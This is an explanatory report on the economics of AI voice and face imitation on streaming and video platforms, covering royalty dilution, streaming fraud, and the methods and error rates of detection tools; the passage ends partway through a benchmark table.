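# The economics of detecting and policing AI imitation on streaming and social platforms

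## What is unauthorised AI imitation, and how does it make money?

Unauthorised AI imitation is AI-made audio, image or video that copies an identifiable person's voice, face or name without that person's permission. It reaches the public mainly through music streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer, and video and social platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. These companies pay many uploaders according to how much people listen or watch, so a passable copy of a famous singer can earn royalties, and a doctored video of a celebrity can earn a share of advertising money. They also receive a great deal of AI-made material that imitates nobody. Most detection software tests only whether AI made a file, not whether the file copies someone without permission, and most published statistics count AI-made files whether or not they imitate anyone.

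### Four cases and one test

A cloned voice is singing or speech generated to sound like a real person by a model that has learned from recordings of that person. A well-known early case is "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song whose anonymous maker used AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. A face deepfake imitates a person's appearance. Software puts the person's face on another body, or animates a photograph, so that they seem to do or say something they never did. Face deepfakes often come with a cloned voice, and they circulate far more on video and social platforms than on music services.

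Another kind of imitation relies on an artist's name and doesn't need to sound like them. Streaming services keep a profile page for each artist, and an uploader who puts a well-known name on a release can get someone else's recording onto that artist's page, where followers will find it among the real albums. The recording may be a voice clone, a generated instrumental or somebody's home demo. Sometimes a release lands on the wrong page by accident because two artists share a name.

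Some fully AI-generated tracks, in which a generative model produced all of the sound, imitate nobody. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music and pictures were both AI-generated, caught on in the summer of 2025, according to Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*. Xania Monet is the avatar of Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who turns her own words into R&B songs with the song generator Suno. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* notes that Monet has reached the Billboard charts and signed a record deal reportedly worth millions. Record labels have sued Suno and its rival Udio for training on copyrighted recordings, and many musicians dislike AI-generated acts on principle, but Monet's songs are not presented as another singer's.

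Spotify's impersonation policy, published in September 2025, allows vocal impersonation only if the impersonated artist has authorised it. The policy covers AI voice clones and "other forms of unauthorized vocal impersonation", so a human mimic who releases records in someone else's voice without permission also breaks it. The policy allows AI recordings that use a singer's voice under licence. In the same announcement, Spotify promised to act against recordings uploaded to another artist's profile, "AI-generated or otherwise", and said it treats all music equally regardless of the tools used to make it.

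The rule is harder to enforce than its wording suggests because permission leaves no trace in the audio. A licensed clone and an unlicensed clone of the same voice could be identical files, and to tell them apart somebody has to see a contract or ask the singer. The rule's plain meaning also doesn't cover style. A generated song that recalls a band's sound, without copying a member's voice or using the band's name, is not an imitation in the sense used here, although listeners may object to it just as much. The entertainment data company Luminate found in 2025 that attitudes were particularly negative towards new AI songs in the style or sound of an existing artist.

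### From upload to payment

Music on streaming services usually "gets delivered by a record label or a distributor", as Oliver Schusser, the Apple vice-president in charge of Apple Music, told Billboard in April 2026. Distributors are companies that deliver recordings from artists and labels to streaming services, and DistroKid and CD Baby are two of the larger ones. Almost anyone can open an account, and some distributors charge a flat yearly fee for unlimited uploads, so adding a hundredth track takes little more than the effort of generating it.

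The uploader gives the distributor an audio file, cover art and text fields that include the title, the artist's name and the songwriters. The distributor sends the package to many services at once. Each service attaches the release to an artist's profile based largely on those text fields, so a false name can put an imitation on the real artist's profile. Once the track is live, the service counts plays, calculates each recording's earnings for the month and pays the label or distributor, which passes the money on to the uploader. Royalties for the underlying song, as opposed to the recording, go separately through publishers and collecting societies.

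Services therefore rely on the distributor, which stands between them and whoever made the track. Apple's *Measuring Impact*, a guide for labels and distributors, tells them to check for impersonation before they deliver anything, and offers daily reports of suspicious plays and monthly reports of plays that Apple has excluded from royalties. Because services pay royalties some time after the plays occur, they can exclude fake plays they spot in time instead of seeking refunds. Apple also requires its suppliers to disclose AI use. According to Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, the company told industry partners in August 2026 that they must tag any content in which AI created "a material portion". A truthful tag shows how a supplier made a track, but not whose voice the track copies or whether the voice's owner agreed.

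Video uploaders post directly to the platform, which sells advertising around the video and gives the channel a cut if it has been admitted to the revenue-sharing programme. YouTube pays channels 55% of the advertising revenue on ordinary videos once they have passed thresholds for subscribers and viewing. A fake view of an ordinary video cheats the advertiser who paid for it but takes nothing directly from other creators. YouTube's short vertical videos work more like music streaming, since the company pools the advertising money and divides creators' share by views. Many face deepfakes do not depend on platform payments. If a false celebrity endorsement persuades viewers to send money to a sham investment scheme, the profit is made outside the platform, so demonetisation (leaving an item online but paying nothing for its plays or views) takes little from the people behind it.

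### The pro rata pool

Music services generally pay royalties from a pool rather than a fixed price per play. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use a pro rata system, which divides the pool according to each recording's share of all streams, so an artist with 2% of the plays receives 2% of the money. Extra plays do not enlarge the pool, which depends on subscriptions and advertising, so whatever a fraudster collects comes out of other people's shares.

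Suppose a small service has $100,000 to distribute for a month in which listeners played tracks 10 million times. Each play is worth one cent, so Ana, a singer with 1 million plays, receives $10,000. If someone uploads generated tracks and has bots play them 100,000 times, the same $100,000 is split across 10.1 million plays, and each is worth about 0.99 cents. Ana still has 1 million plays but receives $9,901. The fraudster collects $990, which is the total that the real artists lose.

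A successful clone of Ana's voice harms her differently, by taking plays that would have gone to her. If it takes 100,000, the total stays at 10 million and each play is still worth a cent, but Ana now has only 900,000 plays.

| What happens in the month | Total plays | Ana receives | The uploader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 10,000,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Bots play generated tracks 100,000 times | 10,100,000 | $9,901 | $990 |
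| Ana's listeners play a clone of her 100,000 times instead of her | 10,000,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Other listeners play the clone 100,000 times on top of their usual listening | 10,100,000 | $9,901 | $990 |

The uploader earns about the same either way, but Ana loses ten times as much when the clone takes her own audience. Bot plays spread the loss over everyone in the pool, and few artists would notice a 1% drop, whereas the loss from diverted plays falls on one artist, who may well notice. The singer SZA complained about this second kind of loss in March 2026, when she said of AI covers of Olivia Dean, a singer who had only just broken through, "She can't even collect the streams."

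The fourth row would look the same if real people chose to play a fully AI-generated track that copies nobody. Artists' groups also count this as harm, and in their February 2026 open letter, "Say No To Suno", they claimed that AI content dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists. They are right about the arithmetic, but any popular new release dilutes the pool in the same way. They see AI tracks as different because of the source of the training material. Fake plays are harmful whatever the training material, because no listener is behind them.

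A service could reduce this effect by paying each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber played, so that a bot account could divert no more than its own subscription. Apple considered alternative royalty models and rejected them, arguing that they would move only a limited amount of money, mostly towards a small number of labels, and that plays of a song would no longer all earn the same rate. Fraud was not part of that reasoning, but the growth of bot-played AI tracks is a reason to consider it.

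### Why people do it

Leaving aside jokes, fan tributes and plain malice, which may earn nothing, the money comes in two ways.

One way to make money from imitation is to use an established artist's audience. Most new music has no listeners, and finding some is the expensive part of a career. A release with a cloned voice or a famous name avoids that expense because people already search for the artist, follow the artist's profile and get recommendations based on it. Real people play the track, at least at first, so checks for bots will not catch it.

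The other is streaming fraud, which Apple calls stream manipulation, in which fraudsters use bots or fake accounts to play tracks and collect the royalties. The fraudster needs no audience, only tracks for the bots to play, and AI generators supply those cheaply. The 2 billion plays that Apple threw out in 2025 corresponded to about $17 million in royalties, or 0.85 cents each, according to *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year* (Ross, 2026). At that rate, $10,000 takes nearly 1.2 million plays. That many plays would stand out on a single song by an unknown act, but spread over a thousand songs they come to about 1,200 each, which looks like the modest following of a thousand minor acts. Before generators existed, somebody had to record, buy or steal those songs. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician whom US prosecutors charged in 2024, used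 hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs in this way.

Spammers also cut tracks short. Services commonly count a play after about 30 seconds, so a track barely longer than that earns more per hour of bot time than a longer one. Spotify lists short tracks, mass uploads and duplicates among the abuses that AI tools have made easier. Much of the attraction for spammers is the growth in Spotify's payouts, from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024.

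Some people combine the two methods. The law firm Venable (2026) describes operators who support mass uploads with bot streaming, impersonation and misleading artist pages, and Apple lists impersonation as a form of stream manipulation. A plausible reason for combining them is that bot plays are harder to spot on an established artist's profile, where they sit among thousands of genuine plays. Operators can also use bots without imitating anyone, or rely on a good clone without bots.

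### How much there is

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published the longest run of figures on AI-generated uploads. When it switched on its detector for AI-generated music in January 2025, it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI Music Just Hit 44% of All Uploads in 2026* (2026), a post on an AI company's blog. Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025) supports that starting point, giving a count of more than 20,000 a day, nearly twice the number four months before. The daily count reached 50,000 in November 2025 and nearly 75,000, or 44% of uploads, in April 2026. By June it was nearly 90,000, and AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

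People play very little fully AI-generated music. It draws 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the 85% is right, genuine listening to these tracks makes up 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer reduces that share by keeping detected tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low figure is weak evidence of how much people would play them if the service recommended them.

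By the same percentages, fraudulent plays of fully AI-generated tracks make up at most about 2.6% of Deezer's streams, a third of the 8% that are fraudulent overall. This estimate is rough because it combines a listening share from mid-2026 with fraud rates from 2025. Still, most fake plays on Deezer seem to go to recordings that its detector does not class as fully AI-generated. Generators have made streaming fraud cheaper, but removing every fully AI-generated track would probably leave most of the fraud in place.

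Apple Music's figures show a similar pattern. Schusser told Billboard that more than a third of the music Apple receives is "100% AI". Reports of the interview differ on how much of it is played. Owsinski, in *Apple Music Has Good and Bad News About AI Music*, gives less than 0.05%. The better supported figure is below 0.5%, because AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* and TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* both quote Schusser as saying, while rounding, that "it's below 0.5% of usage". StreamingMeme's *Apple Music says over a third of uploads are AI-generated* (2026) has him adding that the true share is "much lower than that", so 0.05% may not be far out, but none of his quoted remarks support that figure. The 0.5% refers to plays, although TechRadar's summary wrongly presents it as a share of users. In a letter to the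 industry the following month, described in 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*, Apple gave a looser figure of significantly less than 1% of plays.

The services that report these figures have an interest in how they look. Deezer has sold its detection technology to other companies since January 2026, so it benefits when the problem looks large and its tool looks effective. Apple likes to present its service as clean, and puts manipulated plays below 0.5% of its total, less than a sixteenth of Deezer's rate. Some of that gap may be real, because Apple Music has no free tier and a bot account there generally requires a paid subscription. But each company can count only the fraud it catches, so a service that catches less will also report less.

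Deezer's figures are not fully consistent either. The company detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts the total from January 2025 to August 2026 at more than 42 million. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 that Deezer reports receiving. Deezer may have rescanned older uploads with an improved detector, but that is a guess.

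None of these numbers is a count of imitations. A track by Xania Monet and a counterfeit Drake single each add one to the total, while a home demo posted under Drake's name adds nothing. Spotify's figure of more than 75 million "spammy" tracks removed in a year is no better a guide, because it includes duplicates and other junk of any origin. Sony Music had asked services to take down more than 75,000 deepfakes by March 2025. That figure does count imitations, but only those the company found of its own artists.

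### Measuring a detector's mistakes

In a survey commissioned by Deezer, the polling firm Ipsos played two AI songs and one real one to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% could not tell which was which. Services rely on software instead of listeners to identify AI songs, and four terms describe how well it performs.

A false positive is a legitimate item that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all legitimate items that it flags. A false negative is an item that the detector should flag but misses, and the false negative rate is the share of all the items it should flag that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector was right to flag. The base rate is the share of all uploads that the detector should flag.

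If 100 of 1,000 uploads are clones of real singers, the base rate is 10%. A detector that flags 90 of the clones and, by mistake, 18 of the 900 legitimate tracks has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2%. Of the 108 tracks it flags, 90 are clones, so its precision is 83%.

If the same detector scans 1,000 uploads that include only 10 clones, it catches 9 and wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 legitimate tracks. Its error rates haven't changed, but its precision has dropped to about 31%, so more than two in three of the tracks it flags are legitimate. Close to half of new uploads to Deezer are now AI-made, which gives a detector of AI-made music a very favourable base rate there. Clones of identifiable singers are almost certainly a far smaller share, so a tool that looks for them would need a much lower false positive rate to match that detector's precision.

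## How do platforms detect AI imitations?

Platforms combine several methods to detect AI imitations, and no platform has a single tool that can identify an unauthorised one. Most of these methods were designed for narrower tasks, such as finding copies of a recording or identifying AI-generated files. Four questions matter in an imitation case: whether the upload contains an existing recording, whether a machine made it, whose voice, face or name it uses, and whether that person agreed. Each method can settle at most two of them.

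### Fingerprint matching

Content ID, which YouTube built nearly twenty years ago to protect copyright, finds copies of known recordings. A rights holder, such as a record label, supplies a reference file. Software reduces that file to a fingerprint, a compact record of its most distinctive features. It then fingerprints each new upload and looks for overlaps. Google keeps the details private, but a common technique, which the song-recognition app Shazam made famous, uses spectral landmarks.

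The software cuts a recording into short slices and measures the energy at each frequency in each slice, which gives a map of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. It keeps only the landmarks, the points that are louder than everything near them, because these tend to survive compression and background noise. It then joins neighbouring landmarks into pairs and stores the two frequencies in each pair and the time between them. One pair might be a peak at 1,200 Hz and another at 900 Hz, 0.4 seconds later. Thousands of songs may contain that pair, but if an upload shares several hundred pairs with one reference file, all in the same order and with the same spacing, it almost certainly contains the same recording. Researchers are still refining the method. Deezer (2025), for example, presented PeakNetFP, which combines spectral peaks with a neural network.

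After a match, the rights holder's settings determine what happens. According to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026), the claimant can block the video, track its viewing figures, or monetise it by running advertisements and sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader. Monetising is the most common choice for music. The settings can differ by country, and several claimants can hold different segments of one video. However, YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes whatever the claimant has chosen.

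Audio fingerprinting doesn't help against a new recording in a familiar voice. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* that "I'm Back", an AI-made track almost 12 minutes long that imitates the rapper Eminem, spread on YouTube in September 2026. Eminem never recorded it, so no label had a reference file for it. The landmarks in its fingerprint come from its own notes, beats and breaths, so they would match no genuine Eminem record unless the maker had reused a piece of one.

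Some imitations reuse part of an original recording, which Content ID can detect. If someone keeps a song's official backing track and replaces only the singer's voice with a clone, the instruments can still match the original's fingerprint. Content ID is then detecting the backing track rather than the cloned voice, though the practical result may be the same. Fingerprints can also catch repeat uploads of a fake once somebody has identified the first one and added it to a database.

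### Artifact detectors

Deezer's figures on AI-generated uploads come from a detector that looks for traces a generator leaves in every file it produces. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar et al., 2025) shows mathematically where one such trace comes from.

A digital recording typically contains 44,100 or 48,000 numbers per second. Many music generators first produce a compressed description of the song, with far fewer values per second, and pass it to a decoder, a neural network that expands it into full audio. The decoder does this in several steps, usually with layers called deconvolutions. A deconvolution with a stride of 8 turns each value into eight. Mathematically, this is the same as putting seven zeros after each value and then running a short filter over the result to fill in the gaps.

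The zeros cause the trace. A signal with *f* values per second can represent frequencies only up to *f*/2, and above that limit its spectrum (the energy it has at each frequency) repeats at intervals of *f*. Normally the repeats lie out of range. A deconvolution with stride *k* raises the rate to *k* × *f*, which widens the range and brings the repeats into it. Signals inside these networks also tend to have a constant offset, which appears in the spectrum as a sharp peak at 0 Hz. Each repeat brings a copy of that peak, so the output has peaks at

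0, *f*, 2*f*, 3*f* and so on, up to ⌊*k*/2⌋ × *f*

where ⌊*k*/2⌋ is half the stride, rounded down. A stride of 8 gives five peaks. The filter that follows could in principle cancel them, but it is usually only three to seven values long, and so short a filter can make only broad, gradual changes to a spectrum. Narrow peaks mostly survive it.

The next layer also copies the whole spectrum, including the peaks. Encodec, an open-source audio decoder from Meta, has four such layers, with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together multiply the rate by 320. The version that outputs 48,000 values per second therefore starts from 150 values per second, and the formula predicts 161 peaks, one at every multiple of 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

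This derivation does not depend on the music the model was trained on. Afchar and colleagues checked this by training the same decoder design, DAC, twice on one music collection from different random starting points and once on each of two other collections. The peaks fell in the same places every time, with slight differences in height. Songs from Suno and Udio also show artifacts of this type, but the companies do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot compare the peaks with the models' layers.

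The detector that Afchar and colleagues built on this finding averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the melody into a smooth slope while the fixed peaks stand out. It subtracts the slope, keeps the band between 5 and 16 kHz, and gives each remaining frequency a weight for or against AI generation. The weighted sum decides the result. This classifier has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 20 million in a neural network that does the same job, and it was more than 99% accurate in several laboratory tests. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, says in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that his team first used AI to catch AI, then found that plain signal processing was enough for most generators.

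The same derivation predicts where the detector should fail. Its weights match the peak positions of the generators in its training data, so it can miss songs from a generator with different strides. It recognised nearly all songs from two Suno versions that were absent from its training data, but only about 40% of those from an absent Udio version, probably because Udio had changed its design. Playing a track faster also defeats the detector, because a 10% increase in speed raises a peak at 8,000 Hz by 800 Hz and one at 10,000 Hz by 1,000 Hz.

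Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, fixed the speed problem by measuring frequency on a logarithmic scale, where changing a track's speed shifts every peak by the same distance. Their detector slides one learned pattern along that scale and uses the best fit. The position of that fit also indicates how much the track was sped up or slowed down.

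Other detectors do not rely on a theory of this kind. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared 11 systems, including the method of Afchar and colleagues and several neural networks that learn their own cues from audio or from images of its spectrum. They also catalogued traces unrelated to upsampling, such as chord progressions musicians would not normally use and passages no player could physically perform.

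The trace that a detector finds comes from the generator, whether or not the song imitates someone. If the same version of Suno makes one song in a copy of a singer's voice and another in a voice that copies no one, both songs pass through the same decoder and have spectral peaks at the same frequencies. The detector would flag both songs, but it would not flag a recording by a human mimic.

Deezer's tool cannot identify which part of a track is AI-generated. It measures the strength of the markers in the whole file, and Moussallam says "we are not so sure where they come from". His team is working on analysing vocals and instruments separately. That would matter a good deal for imitation, because a track can combine a cloned voice with a human band.

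Services nevertheless increasingly treat tracks differently depending on whether a machine made them. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that YouTube is excluding fully AI-generated music from subscription payouts, though it can still earn advertising money, and that Tidal will ban it from 9 December 2026. Such rules reduce income from generated tracks equally, whether or not they imitate a singer, and do not affect the income of human mimics.

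### Likeness detection on YouTube

To enroll in YouTube's likeness detection, a person opens YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels, agrees to a biometric search, and submits a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube says verification can take up to five days. YouTube then builds a template of the face from the selfie video and from images in the person's own uploads. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describes this template as a mathematical representation of the face, not a stored photograph.

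YouTube searches each new upload once for faces that match a template. It does not search older videos, so it will not find deepfakes uploaded before a person enrolled. It has to scan every face in a video to find the enrolled ones, but it says it immediately discards data on faces that match nobody. Possible matches go into a review queue, which the enrolled person can filter by views or channel size. For each video, they can request removal as a breach of privacy, request removal for copyright if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online.

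The face match identifies whose likeness is in the video if that person has enrolled, but it is less reliable for telling whether AI was involved. YouTube warns that the queue may include real footage, such as clips from a creator's own videos on other channels, and that it will not remove such footage under its privacy rules.

When someone requests removal, YouTube's staff consider the factors in its privacy guidelines, which include whether the content is realistic, whether the uploader has told viewers that it is synthetic, whether the person is uniquely identifiable, whether the video has value as parody, satire or public-interest material, and whether it shows a public figure in some sensitive behaviour, such as a crime. YouTube may set a higher bar for removing imitations of public officials and well-known people. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube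 stresses that it protects satire of world leaders and that finding a match does not guarantee removal, so it may leave up a satirical deepfake of a minister even though the imitation is unauthorised.

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. The uploader can accept the claim or dispute it on one of four grounds: the person gave documented consent; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it contains no AI alteration; or the person does not appear in it. When an uploader disputes a claim on the ground of consent, YouTube requires them to supply proof of permission. An AI label is no defence, because telling viewers that a face is synthetic is not the same as having the person's consent. Private and unlisted videos can also receive claims.

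YouTube released its likeness detection tool in stages. It announced a partnership with the Hollywood talent agency CAA in December 2024, and by April 2025 it had named its first testers, including MrBeast and the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee. That September, it extended the tool to the Partner Program, through which channels earn a share of advertising revenue (Axios, *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, 2025). The first wave of those creators got access on 21 October, and MacRumors (2025) reported that all of them would have it by January 2026.

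In March 2026 YouTube extended its likeness detection tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. In April it opened the tool to entertainers and their agents, whether or not they had a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In May it extended access to everyone over 18. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) noted that almost any adult user would count as a creator for this purpose, although YouTube still called the feature experimental and did not offer it in every country.

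*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (Axios, March 2026) reported that, according to YouTube, creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice-president of creator products, described most of the tool's matches as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

The remark is useful evidence about the people using the face search at that point, who were mainly professional YouTubers. A fan's edit may be free publicity for them, and some of their matches were real clips that they could not have had removed as fakes anyway. YouTube made the remark before it opened the search to all adults and before the blocking claims. The remark also covers only what the search found, so it is little evidence about scam advertisements that the search missed and none about cloned singers. YouTube put no number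 on "relatively few", so it is hard to compare with anything.

### Matching voices

A singer who wants to find clones needs software that recognises her voice in recordings she never made. The usual approach uses speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network trained on thousands of voices computes from recordings. Two recordings of the same person produce similar lists even when the words differ. The software compares the list for each upload with the list for a recording known to be the singer's, and reports a match if the two are close enough.

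Someone has to set the threshold for how closely two voices must match. A loose threshold accepts other singers as Ana, and a strict one misses Ana. Researchers often summarise performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly accepts other voices as often as it wrongly rejects the right one.

Models trained on speech are much worse at identifying voices when people sing. *Singer Identity Representation Learning using Self-Supervised Techniques* (2024) tested several such models. One had an equal error rate of 0.28% on speech recordings but 12.31% on M4Singer, a singing dataset, where another model's rate was 14.21%. The best models stayed below 10% on a second singing dataset. At a 12.31% rate, a search for one singer among 1,000 recordings by other singers would wrongly return about 123.

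Models trained on speech have trouble recognizing singers partly because singers stretch vowels, change register and follow melodies that others may have written, and producers then add effects. The 2024 comparison found that these models did worse on heavily processed recordings and unusual vocal techniques. Further training on singing helps, as *JukeBox* (2020), a multilingual collection of singing built for this purpose, showed. In the same experiments, adding information about a singer's style made recognition worse, because the style the model had learned from a few songs did not carry over to others.

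Cloned voices are also harder to match to a singer. *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (2024), a study from Deezer's research arm, compared models given full recordings with one given only the isolated vocal. On cloned voices, the full-recording models got much worse, and only the vocal model still performed decently. The full-recording models relied on the backing, so their lists of numbers were better for finding songs with similar instruments than songs with similar singers. This helps with real albums, because singers tend to work with the same producers, but fails when somebody puts a cloned voice over an unfamiliar beat. A platform would therefore do well to separate the vocal from the mix before trying to identify the singer.

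*Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) describes a system that first sets aside poor forgeries, on the grounds that a fake does little harm if nobody could recognise the singer. It then compares the rest with known voices, using a model trained only on authentic recordings. The system outperformed existing ones on both real and fake recordings.

Even a perfect voice match would show only that an upload sounds like a particular artist. The upload could be the artist's own recording or that of someone with a similar voice. To identify a clone, a platform has to combine the match with an artifact detector or a list of the artist's genuine releases.

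YouTube has only just begun to cover voices, and it treats speech and singing separately. In September 2026 it announced that it would add speaking voices to likeness detection. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes this as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, and *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reports that it was due later in the year.

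YouTube had earlier piloted technology for identifying singing voices inside Content ID with a few partners. On 4 December 2026, it began rolling out a tool that scans for AI-generated content imitating a participating artist's singing voice, as Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. The artist can request a match's removal or leave it up. Anyone else who hears a copy of their own voice on YouTube can still report it through the privacy process.

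Letting artists choose between removing a clone and leaving it up is a reasonable way to settle permission, since the artist or a representative probably knows whether a licence exists. Content ID also lets a label take the advertising money from a video that uses its recording, but an artist who finds a clone of her voice cannot yet do the same, according to Flynn. An artist who would have accepted a share of the revenue must either have the track removed or let it run without payment. Diab told Flynn that control had to come first and "may lead to future opportunities".

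### Provenance marks and labels

The methods described so far infer a file's origin from the finished file. Provenance marks record the origin when someone makes or delivers the file, so the platform doesn't have to infer it if the marks are present and accurate.

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that list details such as which tool produced it and how it was later edited. An industry coalition called C2PA maintains the standard. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound. Because credentials are stored alongside the content, they can be lost when someone records the screen or a program converts the file to another format. A watermark can survive some of these changes, but editing can degrade it. Both methods require the generator's developer to add the credentials or watermark, and an imitator can choose a generator whose developer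 does not.

For a mark on AI-made content to reach the audience, the companies that distribute the content also have to keep the mark and show it. YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI-made content since May 2025, and in May 2026 it expanded its use of C2PA records and SynthID to apply labels automatically. Creators can adjust a label in YouTube Studio but cannot remove it when YouTube is highly confident that AI made the video.

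Even an intact mark identifies only the tool that made a video, not whether the person shown consented. In 2026 YouTube introduced avatars that creators can generate from their own face and voice, and videos made with them carry a SynthID watermark and an automatic label. If the same software generated a stranger's face, the video would carry the same watermark and label, and the stranger could still file a likeness claim.

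Music services lean more on declarations by suppliers. According to PPC Land (2026), Apple introduced Transparency Tags in March 2026 to let labels and distributors declare that AI had generated a material portion of the artwork, the sound recording, the composition (including the lyrics) or the music video. Apple's documentation called the tags optional for the time being and stated, of a missing tag, "If omitted, none is assumed." The published specification included no way to check a declaration against the audio. Apple has since told suppliers that they must tag, but a rule without a check mostly adds paperwork for honest suppliers, because someone who uploads a counterfeit Drake single has good reason to leave the tag out.

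Spotify's AI credits also depend on creators and record labels choosing to supply information about how they made a track. Listeners see it through features such as About This Song. Spotify has introduced labels for AI-generated artists as well. The credits can help a listener who wants to know how a producer used AI on an album, but they do little to expose someone who is hiding their use of AI.

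### Approval before release

Spotify has tested a way to protect artists' profiles without analysing the audio. According to Music Week's *Amid concerns about AI fakes, Spotify trials Artist Profile Protection feature*, artists in the trial can approve or decline releases before these appear on their profile. Only approved releases show up there, count towards the artist's statistics and reach the artist's listeners through recommendations. To avoid delaying genuine releases, Spotify gives each artist a code to share with trusted distributors, whose deliveries then go through without review.

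Letting artists decline releases before they appear on their profiles directly addresses releases under a false name, whatever the audio and whether or not the uploader meant to deceive, because artists only have to know which releases are theirs. The folk songwriter Emily Portman, who had to act against an impersonator using her profile, could have declined the release before any of her followers heard it.

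The protection covers only the artist's own profile. If someone uploads a clone of Ana's voice under an invented name, Spotify has no reason to send it to her for approval, and she will learn of it only through a fan or a voice-matching tool. The trial covered deliveries from most providers, not all, and anyone who obtained an artist's key could presumably skip the review. Artists also have to keep up with a queue of releases, which is easier for a touring singer with a manager than for a hobbyist who checks her account twice a year.

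Of these methods, only approval and YouTube's review queues check directly for permission, by asking the person concerned. Software can reduce how much that person has to review, which matters when there are tens of thousands of uploads a day.

| Method | Same recording? | Machine-made? | Whose likeness? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint matching (Content ID) | Yes, if a reference file exists | No | No | Rights holder decides, for the recording only |
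| Artifact detector | No | Yes, for generators similar to those it learned from | No | No |
| Face matching (YouTube) | No | Partly; real footage also appears | Yes, for enrolled people | Enrolled person objects, then YouTube judges |
| Voice matching | No | Not without an artifact detector | Yes, for enrolled voices, with more errors on singing than on speech | Not by itself; on YouTube the artist chooses |
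| Content credentials and watermarks | No | Yes, if the generator adds them and they survive | No | No |
| Self-declared tags and credits | No | Only if the supplier is truthful | No | No |
| Profile approval (Spotify) | No | No | Only the name on the release | Yes, for the artist's own profile |

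## How accurate is detection at platform scale?

Deezer says the artifact detector it runs on new uploads misses about 0.2% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of human-made ones. These rates measure how well the tool identifies AI-generated tracks, so they don't show how often Deezer catches imitations.

The company also applies its AI tag to whole albums instead of single tracks, to reduce errors further. Its announcement doesn't give the rule, but if several tracks must be flagged before an album is tagged, one false flag on a ten-song album would have no effect. This protection is probably weaker than it sounds. Songs on an album tend to share a studio, an engineer and a set of effects, so whatever causes a false flag on one track may cause false flags on the rest. Singles don't get this protection because there are no other tracks to offset an error.

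Confirming a false positive rate this low takes a lot of music. By a common rule of thumb, a test with no errors in *n* trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Deezer would need to scan some 30,000 human tracks without a mistake to be confident of a rate below 1 in 10,000. Its catalogue holds far more music than that from before AI generators existed, so the company is well placed to know the figure. But the announcement does not describe the recordings used, and an average over a large catalogue could hide a much higher rate in one genre.

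### An independent test: MUSEBENCH

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a large independent comparison of detectors using MUSEBENCH, their benchmark of 361,166 tracks. They began with 19,903 human recordings, about half with vocals, and used AI models to write a description of each. Seven open-source generators and Google's Lyria RealTime then made a track from each description, so that detectors couldn't score well just by recognizing differences in genre. Another 20,000 songs, made by Suno and Udio, came from an existing dataset. The rest are human tracks that a generator had remixed, altered copies of AI tracks, and 8,672 older human recordings for a separate test.

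The team trained nine of the 11 detectors, all published designs, on 70% of the human and AI tracks and tested them on 10%, normally using one ten-second clip per track. It sent a smaller sample of 6,490 tracks to the other two, the commercial services Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Unfamiliar" human tracks are the older recordings, which people uploaded to the Free Music Archive, an online music library, before 2010. No modern generator existed then, so any flag on these tracks is a mistake.

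| Detector | Human tracks flagged | AI tracks missed | Unfamiliar human tracks flagged | AI tracks missed after pitch or tempo change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 11.3 |
| AST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 56.5 | 17.0 |
| ViT | 0.3 | 0.3 | 59.3 | 19.9 |
| SpecTTTra | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60.3 | 16.7 |
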